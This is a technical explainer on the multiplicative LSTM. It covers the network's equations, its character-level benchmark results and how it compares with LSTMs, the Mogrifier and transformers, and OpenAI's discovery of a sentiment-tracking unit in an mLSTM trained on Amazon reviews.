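# The multiplicative LSTM and OpenAI's sentiment neuron

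## How the multiplicative LSTM works and why it was proposed

The multiplicative long short-term memory network, or mLSTM, is a recurrent neural network for modelling sequences, especially text. Its distinctive feature is that each input symbol applies its own transformation to the network's memory. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (Krause, 2015), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, first described the design. *Multiplicative LSTM for Sequence Modelling* (Krause, Lu, Murray and Renals, 2016) gave a fuller account. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained an mLSTM on Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked sentiment.

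The mLSTM is a cross between two older networks, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 and the multiplicative recurrent network of 2011.

### Predicting text one character at a time

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. For a character-level model the pieces are single characters, and for a byte-level model they are the bytes in which a computer stores those characters. The product of the successive predictions is the probability of the whole text:

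```
P(x_1, ..., x_T) = P(x_1) · P(x_2 | x_1) · ... · P(x_T | x_1, ..., x_{T-1})
```

Krause's doctoral thesis, *Flexible Neural Architectures for Sequence Modeling* (2019), which includes the mLSTM work, explains that a word-level model with a fixed vocabulary cannot predict a misspelling or a foreign word, while a character-level model can spell out anything. However, working with smaller units means carrying information across more steps. Words in WikiText-2, a standard English test set, average 5.1 bytes, so a byte-level model needs about five times as many steps as a word-level model to cover the same text.

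The usual score is bits per character, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to each actual next character. Suppose that four successive characters received probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. They contribute 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, for an average of 1.75 bits per character. A character given a probability of one in a thousand would contribute about 10 bits. Lower scores are better. The Hutter Prize dataset, the first 100 million bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, contains 205 different byte values, so a model that gave them all equal probability would score log₂ 205, or about 7.68. The score also measures compression, because a standard technique called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to compress the text to almost exactly that many bits per character.

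### The recurrent network and the LSTM

A recurrent network reads one character at a time and carries its summary of the text in a vector of numbers, the hidden state h. Each character enters as a one-hot vector x, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that belongs to that character. Leaving out constant terms, the plain version updates its state like this:

```
ĥ_t = W_hh h_{t-1} + W_hx x_t
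h_t = tanh(ĥ_t)
```

The W's are matrices of learned weights, and tanh squashes each entry of the pre-activation ĥ into the range from −1 to 1. Because x_t is one-hot, the product W_hx x_t is one column of W_hx, so each character has its own fixed vector, which the network adds to the transformed old state. The network then converts h_t into probabilities for the next character using another matrix and a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1.

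Plain recurrent networks are hard to train. Training works by tracing each error back through the steps that led to it, and every step back multiplies the signal by W_hh again (and by the slope of the tanh). Over many steps the signal tends to fade to nothing or to blow up. The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases this with a second, longer-lasting vector, the cell state c, and with gates that control access to it:

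```
i_t = σ(W_ix x_t + W_ih h_{t-1})        input gate
f_t = σ(W_fx x_t + W_fh h_{t-1})        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_ox x_t + W_oh h_{t-1})        output gate
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ tanh(ĥ_t)   cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                   hidden state
```

Here ĥ_t has the same form as before, σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of each old cell value to keep, the input gate how much new information to add, and the output gate how much of the cell to pass to the rest of the network. When the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, a cell can keep a value almost unchanged for hundreds of steps. The forget gate was added in 2000; in the original design, the cell kept its whole old value.

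### A separate transition for each letter

In a plain recurrent network, the previous state and the next letter contribute to the pre-activation ĥ through separate terms that are added together. Changing the next letter from b to a therefore shifts ĥ by the a-column of W_hx minus the b-column, regardless of what the network has read so far. Only the tanh applied afterwards can make the effect of that change depend on context.

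Krause and colleagues picture the possible futures of the network as a tree, with one branch for each letter at every step. To remember anything for long, the network needs W_hh h_{t-1} to be large compared with the letter's contribution, but then the next states are highly correlated across letters. If the letter's contribution is large instead, it largely wipes out the old state. In *On Multiplicative Integration with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured the two terms in a plain network of 2,048 units trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, and found that the letter's term was much smaller. They suggest this is because training updates each letter's column of weights only when that letter appears. Starting the letter weights at a larger scale improved the plain network, which is consistent with the letter's term having been too small.

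*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) gives an example of why the context should matter. After "fix" or "break", the ending "ing" is quite likely. If the hidden state records that the text so far could be a verb stem, and the next letter is "i", then "n" is a good guess for the letter after that. Either fact alone gives less than half as much evidence for "n". The network has to detect when both are true, which suggests multiplying them.

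A tensor RNN makes the state transition depend directly on the current letter by replacing the single matrix W_hh with a separate learned matrix for each letter. The drawback is that these matrices make the model very large. One of the mLSTMs in the 2016 paper had 205 byte values and 1,900 hidden units. With those figures, a tensor RNN would need 205 × 1,900², or about 740 million, weights for the transitions alone.

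Sutskever and colleagues therefore built each letter's matrix out of shared parts. Their multiplicative RNN uses, in the notation of Krause and colleagues,

```
W_hh(x_t) = W_hm diag(W_mx x_t) W_mh
```

The rightmost matrix, W_mh, first turns the old state into a list of intermediate values, or factors. The diagonal matrix then multiplies each factor by a number that depends on the letter, and W_hm mixes the results back into the hidden units. Only the middle step depends on the letter, so all letters share the two big matrices and differ only in how they weight the factors. With 1,900 factors, the number of weights falls to 2 × 1,900² + 205 × 1,900, about 7.6 million.

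An example with two units and two letters shows the difference between the multiplicative network and a plain one. Let W_mh and W_hm both be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and give letter a the vector (1, −1) and letter b the vector (0.5, 2). The plain network also has the identity for W_hh, but it adds these vectors instead of multiplying by them.

| Previous state | Adding a | Adding b | Difference | Multiplying by a | Multiplying by b | Difference |
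|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 3) | (0.5, −3) | (1, −1) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −3) |
| (2, 0) | (3, −1) | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, −3) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With addition, the difference between the two letters' results is the same in both rows. With multiplication, it depends on the state. Letter a flips the sign of the second unit and letter b doubles it, so if that unit is at zero, both letters leave it there. The full multiplicative RNN also keeps the additive letter term W_hx x_t, so each letter affects the next state in both ways.

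With only 7.6 million weights, the factorised form cannot reproduce every possible setting of the tensor RNN's 740 million. *A Tensor Decomposition Perspective on Second-order RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the factorised form is a CP decomposition, and that the network becomes as expressive as the tensor RNN once it has enough factors. The paper's general bound guarantees this at 389,500 factors for the sizes above, about two hundred times the 1,900 in use. Far fewer factors can still be useful, since in the paper's character-level tests some combination of factors and hidden units always beat both the plain network and the full tensor network of equal size.

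Multiplicative RNNs were also hard to train. Each effective weight is a sum of products of three learned numbers, and when one of them is tiny and another large, the tiny one receives a very large gradient and the large one a very small gradient. Sutskever and colleagues got around this with Hessian-free optimisation, a more computationally intensive method that takes the curvature of the error into account. Training took five days on eight graphics processors. Krause and colleagues add that old information can't easily bypass the multiplications, so the network may struggle to keep it.

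### The mLSTM itself

The LSTM has such a bypass in its cell state. Krause and colleagues combined the two networks by computing the factor values first, as an intermediate state m_t, and putting m_t wherever the LSTM uses h_{t-1}:

```
m_t = (W_mx x_t) ⊙ (W_mh h_{t-1})
ĥ_t = W_hx x_t + W_hm m_t
i_t = σ(W_ix x_t + W_im m_t)
f_t = σ(W_fx x_t + W_fm m_t)
o_t = σ(W_ox x_t + W_om m_t)
```

The updates of c_t and h_t are unchanged. The letter now first rescales the old hidden state, then combines with the rescaled state to determine the new content for the cell and the three gates that control the cell.

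An LSTM with n hidden units has four n-by-n recurrent matrices, one for ĥ and one for each gate. The mLSTM adds a fifth, W_mh, so it has 5n² recurrent weights instead of 4n². With 1,900 units, that is about 18 million instead of 14.4 million. The increase is this small because ĥ and the gates share one intermediate state, m_t. Giving each of the four its own would take 8n² weights. *Multiplicative Models for Recurrent Language Modeling* (2019) examined this sharing and contends that it does no significant harm when the parameter counts are equal.

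In the doctoral thesis, Krause adds that an mLSTM can copy any LSTM of the same size exactly. If every entry of W_mx is 1 and W_mh is the identity, m_t equals h_{t-1}. The mLSTM can therefore compute anything the LSTM can, though this does not guarantee that training will find anything better.

A rival design appeared in the same year. The multiplicative integration of Wu and colleagues also multiplies the letter's contribution by the state's, wherever a recurrent network would add them:

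```
α ⊙ (W x_t) ⊙ (U h_{t-1}) + β_1 ⊙ (U h_{t-1}) + β_2 ⊙ (W x_t) + b
```

The network already had the matrices W and U, and α, β_1, β_2 and b are vectors, so the method adds almost no parameters. No second matrix follows the product, so the letter can scale what each unit receives but cannot remix the scaled values among the units as W_hm does. Lizaire and colleagues therefore classify the method as a special case of the factorised network in which the outgoing matrix is diagonal. Krause's thesis also claims that no transformation turns an LSTM into its multiplicative-integration version. That is true for the bare product but not for the general form above, which Wu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, because the general form becomes the ordinary additive formula when α is 0 and both β's are 1.

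### The argument from surprise, and what gates already do

Krause and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of recurrent networks, their slow recovery from mistakes. A hidden state has limited room, so at every step the network keeps some information and overwrites the rest. When an unexpected character arrives, the network has already chosen what to keep based on a different prediction of where the text was going. The state can end up of little use for prediction, and may take many steps to recover. A network whose transition varies strongly with the input character could change its interpretation of the context at once, without erasing the old state to make room. An mLSTM's advantage over an LSTM should therefore be largest just after a surprising character, and Krause and colleagues test this prediction.

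An LSTM already multiplies. Its forget gate depends on the current letter and scales the old cell state, so the same memory can be scaled quite differently for different letters. The constant difference between letters applies to the plain network, but in an LSTM it applies only to the quantities that enter the squashing functions. Krause and colleagues accept that gates multiply but think them limited for this purpose, so the disagreement is over how much extra freedom a network with gates needs. A gate mixes the letter with the hidden state before it acts, and it stays between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a value but never enlarge it or turn it negative. In an mLSTM, the letter's factors can take any value, and they sit between two full matrices.

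Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) provide some evidence for the reply in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They studied networks whose new state is purely a product of the old state and the input, with no tanh and no added terms. Such a network can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states according to the symbols it reads. Each hidden unit can stand for one state, with the current state's unit set to 1 and the others to 0, and each symbol's matrix moves the 1 to the next state's unit. Their factorised version has the same form as the transition in the multiplicative RNN.

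Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained each network on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested it on sequences of 500. One task was to imitate random state machines, scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LSTM and the factorised network both scored perfectly up to 10 states, but at 25 states the LSTM dropped to 0.64 while the factorised network was still perfect. On chains of modular additions, subtractions and multiplications, the LSTM was perfect up to modulus 10, while the factorised network stayed below 0.4 from modulus 3 upwards. Only the full tensor version did well throughout. Ebrahimi and Memisevic suspect that the LSTM's gates and squashing functions supply the multiplication it needs. The tasks were small and synthetic, and none of the networks was an mLSTM, but the results give no reason to think that factorised transitions work better than gates in general.

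### Input-dependent transitions in recent models

Interest in the question has revived because many newer recurrent networks gave up some of the LSTM's capabilities. State-space models such as Mamba keep the update linear in the state, which lets hardware process a long sequence in parallel. Mamba's transition matrix depends on the input, but it is diagonal. As *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) points out, diagonal matrices commute, so their combined effect on the old state doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. In the two-letter example above, reading a then b multiplies the state by (0.5, −2), and so does reading b then a. Placing full matrices on either side of the diagonal one, as the multiplicative RNN does, removes this limitation.

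The loss limits state tracking. *M²RNN* (2026) recounts a 2024 result by Merrill and colleagues that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, linear recurrent networks with fixed or diagonal transitions cannot follow arbitrary reshufflings of five objects. Input-dependent transitions that are not diagonal can overcome this limit. Grazzi and colleagues found that networks whose transitions have only positive eigenvalues cannot even solve parity, the question of whether a string holds an odd number of 1s. A network can solve parity by flipping a sign at each 1, much as the letter a does in the example. Exact claims like these need care because *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) analyses one idealised diagonal model under several kinds of arithmetic and gets a different answer for each.

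Several recent designs have moved back towards richer transitions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and PD-SSM as examples, and notes that linear recurrent networks remain weak at recalling specific items from a long text because their state has a fixed size. *Bilinear Input Modulation for Mamba* (2026) adds a factorised product of state and input to Mamba, with a tanh on the state's part to keep training stable. Unrestricted matrices would require much more computation because these models could no longer update their state entry by entry, and long products of such matrices can vanish or explode. Ebrahimi and Memisevic likewise report that the parameter count of their full version grows roughly with the cube of the number of hidden units.

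The theorems about linear models do not apply to the LSTM or the mLSTM, which have squashing functions between steps. They are a good reason to use input-dependent transitions in networks that have no other source of multiplication, but a much weaker reason to add them to an LSTM.

In recent literature, "mLSTM" can also mean the "matrix LSTM" in *xLSTM* (2024), which enlarges each memory cell from a single number to a matrix and stores pairs of keys and values in it. The matrix LSTM drops the recurrent mixing between memory cells so that it can run in parallel, whereas the multiplicative LSTM is built around such mixing. Ebrahimi and Memisevic mean the matrix version when they name the "MLSTM" among networks that fail to learn state tracking over arbitrary lengths.

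## Benchmark results on Wikipedia and other text

Krause and colleagues tested the mLSTM mainly on the Hutter Prize dataset, also known as enwik8. It comes from the English Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006, according to Mahoney's *About the Test Data*. The raw file includes XML, wiki markup and some passages in other languages and scripts. By convention, researchers train on the first 90 million bytes, choose settings on the next 5 million (the validation set) and report the score on the last 5 million.

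The Hutter Prize itself is a separate contest, begun in 2006, to compress the whole file, and the size of the decompression program counts towards the total. In the language-modelling benchmark, a model trains on 90% of the text, and neither that text nor the size of the model's weights counts towards its score. The best mLSTM has 46 million weights, which at four bytes each would take up 184 megabytes, nearly twice the size of the file. The last winner on this file, in 2017, compressed it to 15.3 megabytes, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. That is about 1.22 bits per character, close to the mLSTM's best benchmark score of 1.24, but the winner's figure covers all 100 million bytes and includes the compressor's own code.

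### The workshop paper and dynamic evaluation

Krause and colleagues presented their first results at a 2017 ICLR workshop. They trained mLSTMs and two-layer LSTMs of about 3 to 20 million parameters for four passes over the data, and the mLSTM did better at every size. The best mLSTM scored 1.42 bits per character, compared with 1.53 for the best two-layer LSTM. Recurrent highway networks, which put several layers of processing between one character and the next, had already reached 1.32.

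The mLSTM reached the paper's headline score of 1.19 with dynamic evaluation. Krause and colleagues split the test text into 50-byte segments. After the network predicted a segment and they recorded its loss, they took one training step on that segment. They then ran the network through the segment again, so that its hidden state reflected the new weights, and moved on to the next one.

Dynamic evaluation is legitimate because the network learns only from text it has already predicted. But it gives the network an advantage over a static one, whose weights stay fixed. If an unusual name recurs in an article, the weights shift to make that name more likely. The fair comparison is therefore with other adapting networks. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) had used dynamic evaluation on the same data, which lowered his seven-layer LSTM's score from 1.67 to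 1.33. Krause and colleagues tested on the last 4 million bytes instead of the last 5 million to match his test. Their own two-layer LSTM scored 1.32 with adaptation, so the mLSTM led it by 0.13 bits, little more than its static lead of 0.11. Most of the drop from 1.42 to 1.19 came from dynamic evaluation, which helped the ordinary LSTM almost as much.

### Recovery after a surprise

Krause and colleagues used the same two networks to test their prediction that an mLSTM recovers faster from unexpected input. They picked the 10% of test characters with the highest average loss across the two networks, then measured the losses on the four characters after each one.

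| Characters | Two-layer LSTM (bits) | mLSTM (bits) | mLSTM's lead (bits) | Lead as a share of the LSTM's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.11 | 7% |
| Surprising characters | 6.29 | 6.27 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| 1 step later | 2.48 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 9% |
| 2 steps later | 2.25 | 2.04 | 0.21 | 9% |
| 3 steps later | 1.79 | 1.61 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 4 steps later | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.16 | 10% |

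Measured in bits, the mLSTM's lead was twice as large just after a surprise as it was overall, and it shrank over the following steps, much as predicted. But both networks have a higher loss after a surprise, which leaves more room for improvement. As a proportion of the loss, the lead grew only from 7% to 9 or 10%.

Even that increase may not be real. The surprising characters account for over 40% of each network's total loss, and the two networks predict them almost equally well. Without those characters, the loss is about 1.00 bits per character for the LSTM and 0.88 for the mLSTM, a lead of 12%. The mLSTM's lead after a surprise is unremarkable compared with that figure. The calculation is rough, since some of the characters that follow a surprise are surprising themselves. The results are consistent with the mLSTM recovering faster from surprises, but a network that was only better at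 predicting ordinary text could produce much the same pattern.

### The 2017 revision

In October 2017, Krause and colleagues revised the paper, using a more standard training method and the usual 90-5-5 split. An mLSTM with 1,900 hidden units and 20 million parameters scored 1.40. They then added a layer that turns each byte into a list of 400 numbers, and weight normalisation, which trains the length and direction of each weight vector separately. These changes raised the parameter count to 22 million and worsened the score to 1.44.

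Variational dropout brought the score down to 1.28. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The variational form keeps the same units off for a whole sequence. The improvement of 0.16 was larger than the mLSTM's 0.11 lead over the two-layer LSTM in the workshop paper. A bigger version, with 2,800 hidden units, 46 million parameters and heavier dropout, reached 1.24.

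The mLSTM's score was narrowly the best so far for a single neural network without adaptation. The Fast-Slow LSTM had reached 1.25 with 47 million parameters, and recurrent highway networks were now at 1.27 with 46 million. Krause and colleagues point out that the mLSTM is easier to run in parallel because it needs only two matrix multiplications in sequence at each step, while highway networks use a depth of up to 10.

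Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, had improved the adaptation method a month before the revision and brought the same 46-million-parameter design down to 1.08. They shortened the segments to 20 characters and changed the update of the weights θ to this:

```
θ ← θ − η · g / (√MS + ε) + λ · (θ_0 − θ) ⊙ r
```

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the segment just predicted, and MS is each weight's average squared gradient on the training data. Dividing by √MS gives smaller steps to weights whose gradients are usually large. The last term pulls every weight back towards its trained value θ_0, so that adaptation to older text fades. The factor r, which is √MS divided by its mean, makes this pull stronger for weights with usually large gradients. The constants η and λ set the strength of the gradient step and the pull, and ε keeps the division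 stable.

Storing a full set of adapted weights for every text takes a lot of memory, so Krause and colleagues also tried adapting only an added 500-by-500 matrix that acts on some of the hidden units. This cut the number of adapted weights to about 0.5% of the total and still gave 1.13 bits per character. The benefit of full adaptation peaked after two or three thousand characters on Wikipedia text, but kept growing on Spanish parliamentary speeches, which were very different from the training data.

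### Other texts

The text8 dataset is 100 million characters of Wikipedia text containing only the 26 letters and spaces. The large mLSTM, using settings from the Hutter Prize data, scored 1.27 bits per character and tied with a recurrent highway network for the best result. Dynamic evaluation lowered this to 1.19. A comparison between a small mLSTM and a small LSTM is better evidence about the architecture, because Krause and colleagues trained both themselves. The mLSTM, with 450 hidden units, scored 1.59 and the LSTM, with 512, scored 1.64, although the mLSTM had slightly fewer parameters.

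Language models for WikiText-2 usually predict whole words, and researchers score them by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words. The byte-level mLSTM scored 1.2649 bits per character (here, per byte). The test file has 1,256,449 bytes and 245,569 words, so the conversion is:

```
1.2649 × 1,256,449 / 245,569 ≈ 6.472 bits per word
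2^6.472 ≈ 88.8
```

Word-level LSTMs with similar dropout had scored 87.0 and 93.1. The mLSTM was at a disadvantage because it had to allow for any word and predict details, such as line breaks, that the word-level version of the text omits. Still, better-tuned word-level LSTMs had already reached about 66.

The workshop paper also includes a test on the proceedings of the European Parliament. Krause and colleagues used an LSTM with 2,200 hidden units and an mLSTM with 1,900, which gives them similar numbers of recurrent weights. They trained both models on 100 million characters of English, on the same amount of Spanish, and on the two languages together.

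| Network | English | Spanish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| mLSTM | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

The mLSTM was ahead by 0.08 bits on English, 0.06 on Spanish and 0.10 on the mixture. Krause and colleagues take this as a sign that its advantage grows on harder tasks. The growth is small and is based on one score for each model on each dataset.

### Architecture and tuning

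It is hard to tell how much of the mLSTM's success came from its architecture, because a network's score also depends heavily on how well it is tuned. In the 2017 revision, Krause and colleagues trained a rival design, the multiplicative-integration LSTM of Wu and colleagues, with almost the same settings as their own 20-million-parameter mLSTM. The rival scored 1.53 and the mLSTM 1.40. But Wu and colleagues had reported 1.44 for their design with only 17 million parameters, so the settings probably suited the mLSTM better. Krause and colleagues caution that the experiment "cannot conclusively prove anything" about which design is better.

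The ordinary LSTM also improved a lot with tuning. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned a four-layer LSTM with 46 million parameters by automated search, and it reached 1.30. In his doctoral thesis, Krause calls this a strong baseline and notes that the mLSTM beat it.

In *Mogrifier LSTM*, Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019) trained a four-layer LSTM with 48 million parameters that scored 1.195, better than the mLSTM's 1.24. With dynamic evaluation, it scored 1.051, compared with 1.08 for the mLSTM. They suggest that some earlier LSTMs did badly because training traced errors back through only 50 characters, too few for character-level text. Their LSTM used 500, while the 2017 mLSTMs used 200 to 250.

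This comparison isn't fair to the mLSTM, though, since Melis and colleagues took its score from the earlier paper and didn't retrain it with their own methods. They did retrain it on the word-level Penn Treebank, tuning every network in the same way. There the mLSTM reached a validation perplexity of 57.8 and the LSTM 57.5. When they retrained an LSTM with fixed settings, its perplexity varied by about 0.2, so the two networks performed about equally well. This is the best-controlled comparison of the two designs, but it may understate how well the mLSTM models characters. The Penn Treebank has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and most of them appear too rarely for a network to learn much about how each should transform its memory.

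Melis and colleagues' own design, the Mogrifier, gives better evidence for making the transition depend on the input. Before each LSTM step, the previous hidden state rescales the input, then the rescaled input rescales the hidden state, alternating for five or six rounds with scaling factors between 0 and 2. With equal tuning, the Mogrifier reached a validation perplexity of 54.1 in the same Penn Treebank comparison and scored 1.146 on the Hutter Prize data, both much better than the LSTM's results.

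The Mogrifier differs from the mLSTM in two ways that may matter: the input and hidden state influence each other in both directions, and the factors are bounded. Melis and colleagues say the mLSTM's unbounded factors make it sensitive to its starting weights and unstable in training. They also tried letting the Mogrifier's factors flip the sign of a value, as an mLSTM's can, but could not get it to work. The Mogrifier did not recover faster than the LSTM after a surprising input, so its better results did not come from the mechanism that Krause and colleagues had proposed for the mLSTM.

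### Transformers and current compressors

By then transformers had overtaken all of these networks. A transformer does not have to squeeze the past into a single state. It keeps a separate hidden state for each recent character and can look back at any of them. Melis and colleagues list the scores of Transformer-XL, a 2019 model, beside those of the recurrent networks:

| Model | Parameters | Static | With dynamic evaluation |
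|---|---|---|---|
| mLSTM (2017 revision) | 46 million | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| LSTM, four layers | 48 million | 1.195 | 1.051 |
| Mogrifier, four layers | 48 million | 1.146 | 1.012 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 million | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Transformer-XL, 24 layers | 277 million | 0.993 | 0.940 |

Without dynamic evaluation, the transformer had a clear lead over a Mogrifier of about the same size, but it had almost no lead with it. Dynamic evaluation may have helped the Mogrifier more because it gives a recurrent network another way to use repeated patterns, which a transformer can already look up. The largest transformer still had the best score in both columns.

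In 2020, the Hutter Prize replaced enwik8 with enwik9, which is ten times as long and begins with the same text. The current rules forbid graphics processors and limit memory to 10 gigabytes. An essay on gwern.net, *hutter prize*, criticizes the contest as "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws". The winner in September 2024, fx2-cmix, compressed the file to 110.8 megabytes, or 0.89 bits per character. Entries can still use small recurrent networks under the prize's limits. One undated entry, *cmix-obias*, published on Hugging Face, includes a byte-level LSTM with 256 cells.

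Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors on the same file without those hardware limits. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes an entry that uses a transformer with 163 million parameters as its only predictor. It compressed the file to 105.39 megabytes, or 0.84 bits per character, including the decoder. Like a network under dynamic evaluation, the transformer keeps learning from the text it has just processed. The decoder repeats the same learning as it unpacks the file, so the compressed file does not need to contain the final weights. He chose between configurations using trial runs on enwik8 before compressing the full file.

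The entry ranked second when He submitted it in September 2026. By November, a dozen compressors could beat it, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026). All of them combine neural networks with other methods. The transformer needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week to compress or unpack the file.

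## How OpenAI found a sentiment unit in a model of Amazon reviews

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI used a much larger mLSTM to test whether a network that learns only to predict the next byte also picks up high-level features of the text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they tested this with sentiment, or how positive or negative a piece of writing is.

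Computer vision researchers were already training networks on labelled photographs and reusing the networks' internal values, called representations, for other tasks. Skip-thought vectors, introduced in 2015, were one attempt to get representations of sentences without labels. A skip-thought network turns a sentence into a list of numbers and uses it to predict the sentences before and after. Supervised models, which learn from labelled examples of the task itself, still did better, even with only a few thousand labels.

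Radford and colleagues suspected two causes for the weak results of skip-thought networks. The networks learned from books, in which romance and fantasy were the most common genres, but some of the tests used reviews of consumer goods. The networks also had limited capacity, so they may have kept the gist of a sentence and lost the details that a classifier needs. Radford and colleagues therefore trained a large network on text similar to the test material. Because they changed both the network's size and its training text, their results cannot show how much each change mattered.

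Sutskever had a more general reason to expect success. In the interview transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he recalls believing that a network must extract the hidden regularities in text to compress it really well, which means predicting it well.

### Training on 82 million reviews

Radford and colleagues trained the model on Amazon product reviews from May 1996 to July 2014. Without duplicates, the dataset contained over 82 million reviews and 38 billion bytes, about 380 times the size of the Hutter Prize dataset. They avoided the usual small benchmarks because scores on them depend mostly on regularisation (methods such as dropout that keep a network from memorising its training text).

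To choose an architecture, the OpenAI researchers trained smaller candidates for one pass over the data and compared how well each predicted the text. At the settings they tried, the mLSTM learned faster than the LSTM, both per byte read and per hour of training. The two networks in their plot had the same hidden-state size, so the mLSTM had about a quarter more recurrent weights. They chose the mLSTM only for its predictions, and they don't report testing whether an ordinary LSTM would have learned sentiment equally well.

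The final model had a single layer of 4,096 units, which gives about 84 million recurrent weights by the 5n² formula. The model read the text once, in batches of 128 sequences, each 256 bytes long, and training updated the weights about a million times. Training propagated errors back through at most 256 bytes, but the network carried its state over from one sequence to the next, so it could retain information for longer. Training took about a month on four Nvidia graphics processors, at 12,500 characters per second, according to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). The finished model scored 1.12 bits per byte, which is not comparable with the mLSTM's scores on Wikipedia because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

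### The probe and the L1 penalty

To find out what the model had learned, Radford and colleagues froze its weights and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as its input. They first prepared each test text to look like a training review. A newline marked the boundary between reviews in the training data, so they replaced any newline within the text with a space, then put a newline and a space at the front and a space at the end. They set the model's states to zero and ran it through the whole text, byte by byte. The 4,096 values of the final cell state, c_T, were the representation. After a tanh, they went into a logistic regression:

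```
z = tanh(c_T)
P(positive) = σ(w · z + b)
loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ Σ_j |w_j|
```

The probe learns one weight w_j for each unit and a constant b. The last term of the loss is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Earlier work on these tests used an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights instead.

The choice between L1 and L2 affects which units the probe uses. Suppose unit A is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, unit B follows the same pattern at half the strength, and the probe's weighted sum must be 1 for a positive review. The probe can give A a weight of 1 and ignore B, or it can give A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.4, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. The L1 penalty is 1 for A alone and 1.2 for both. The L2 penalty is also 1 for A alone, but only 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 for both. L2 therefore spreads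 the weight over every unit that helps a little, while L1 concentrates it on the most efficient unit and sets many of the others to exactly zero.

Radford and colleagues had switched to L1 regularization because it worked better when they had very few labels. According to OpenAI, they then noticed that the probe used surprisingly few of the units. They checked how much each unit contributed on various datasets and found one that was highly predictive of sentiment by itself. L1 can give weight to only one unit even when others carry the same information more weakly, so units with zero weight may still be related to sentiment.

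### Results on sentences

The probe on all 4,096 units did best on sentences from reviews.

| Test | Material | Best earlier accuracy (%) | mLSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | Sentences from film reviews | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| MR | Sentences from film reviews | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| CR | Sentences from product reviews | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective sentences | 95.5 | 94.6 |
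| MPQA | Positive or negative phrases from the news | 93.3 | 88.5 |

An ensemble of 30 models held the earlier record on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The dataset has almost 77,000 labels, including labels for phrases within sentences, but Radford and colleagues used only the 6,920 labels for whole sentences. They call it confusing that the model did not also set a record on the finer-grained version of the task, where it scored 52.9% and the earlier record was 53.6%.

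The treebank and MR draw on the same film reviews, so they are not fully independent evidence. The largest improvement, on CR, is the least reliable because CR consists of sentences from Amazon reviews, and Radford and colleagues think it almost certainly overlaps with their training text. The model never saw the test labels, but it may have been trained to predict sentences in the test. The 3.8-point gain on MR is more convincing because MR comes from the website Rotten Tomatoes. A classifier that uses only words and word pairs scored 79.4% on MR, so the representation seems to capture more than which words a sentence contains.

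The MPQA task also involves classifying opinions as positive or negative, but the model did slightly worse on it than the best version of skip-thought vectors, which scored 89.3%. The model's representation of sentiment worked much better on reviews than on other kinds of opinion.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the probe needed an average of 11 labelled examples over 100 runs to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920. With 232, it matched the ensemble that held the record. This approach reduced only the number of labels needed, since the model had first been trained on 82 million reviews.

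Surprisingly, 11 labels are enough to fit weights for 4,096 units. If each unit were an independent coin flip, about four would match or oppose all 11 labels by chance. Radford and colleagues cite an earlier result that L1 reduces the number of examples a classifier needs when most features are irrelevant. It probably also helped that the sentiment unit's values differ widely between positive and negative reviews, because the probe can then use that unit with a small weight, which L1 penalizes only lightly.

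### What a single unit can do

Radford and colleagues tested the unit by itself on the IMDB dataset of whole film reviews. They fitted one threshold to its final value and classified reviews on one side as positive and those on the other as negative. This classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, and the best earlier method had reached 94.09%. In a histogram, the unit's final values form two groups that clearly separate positive from negative reviews.

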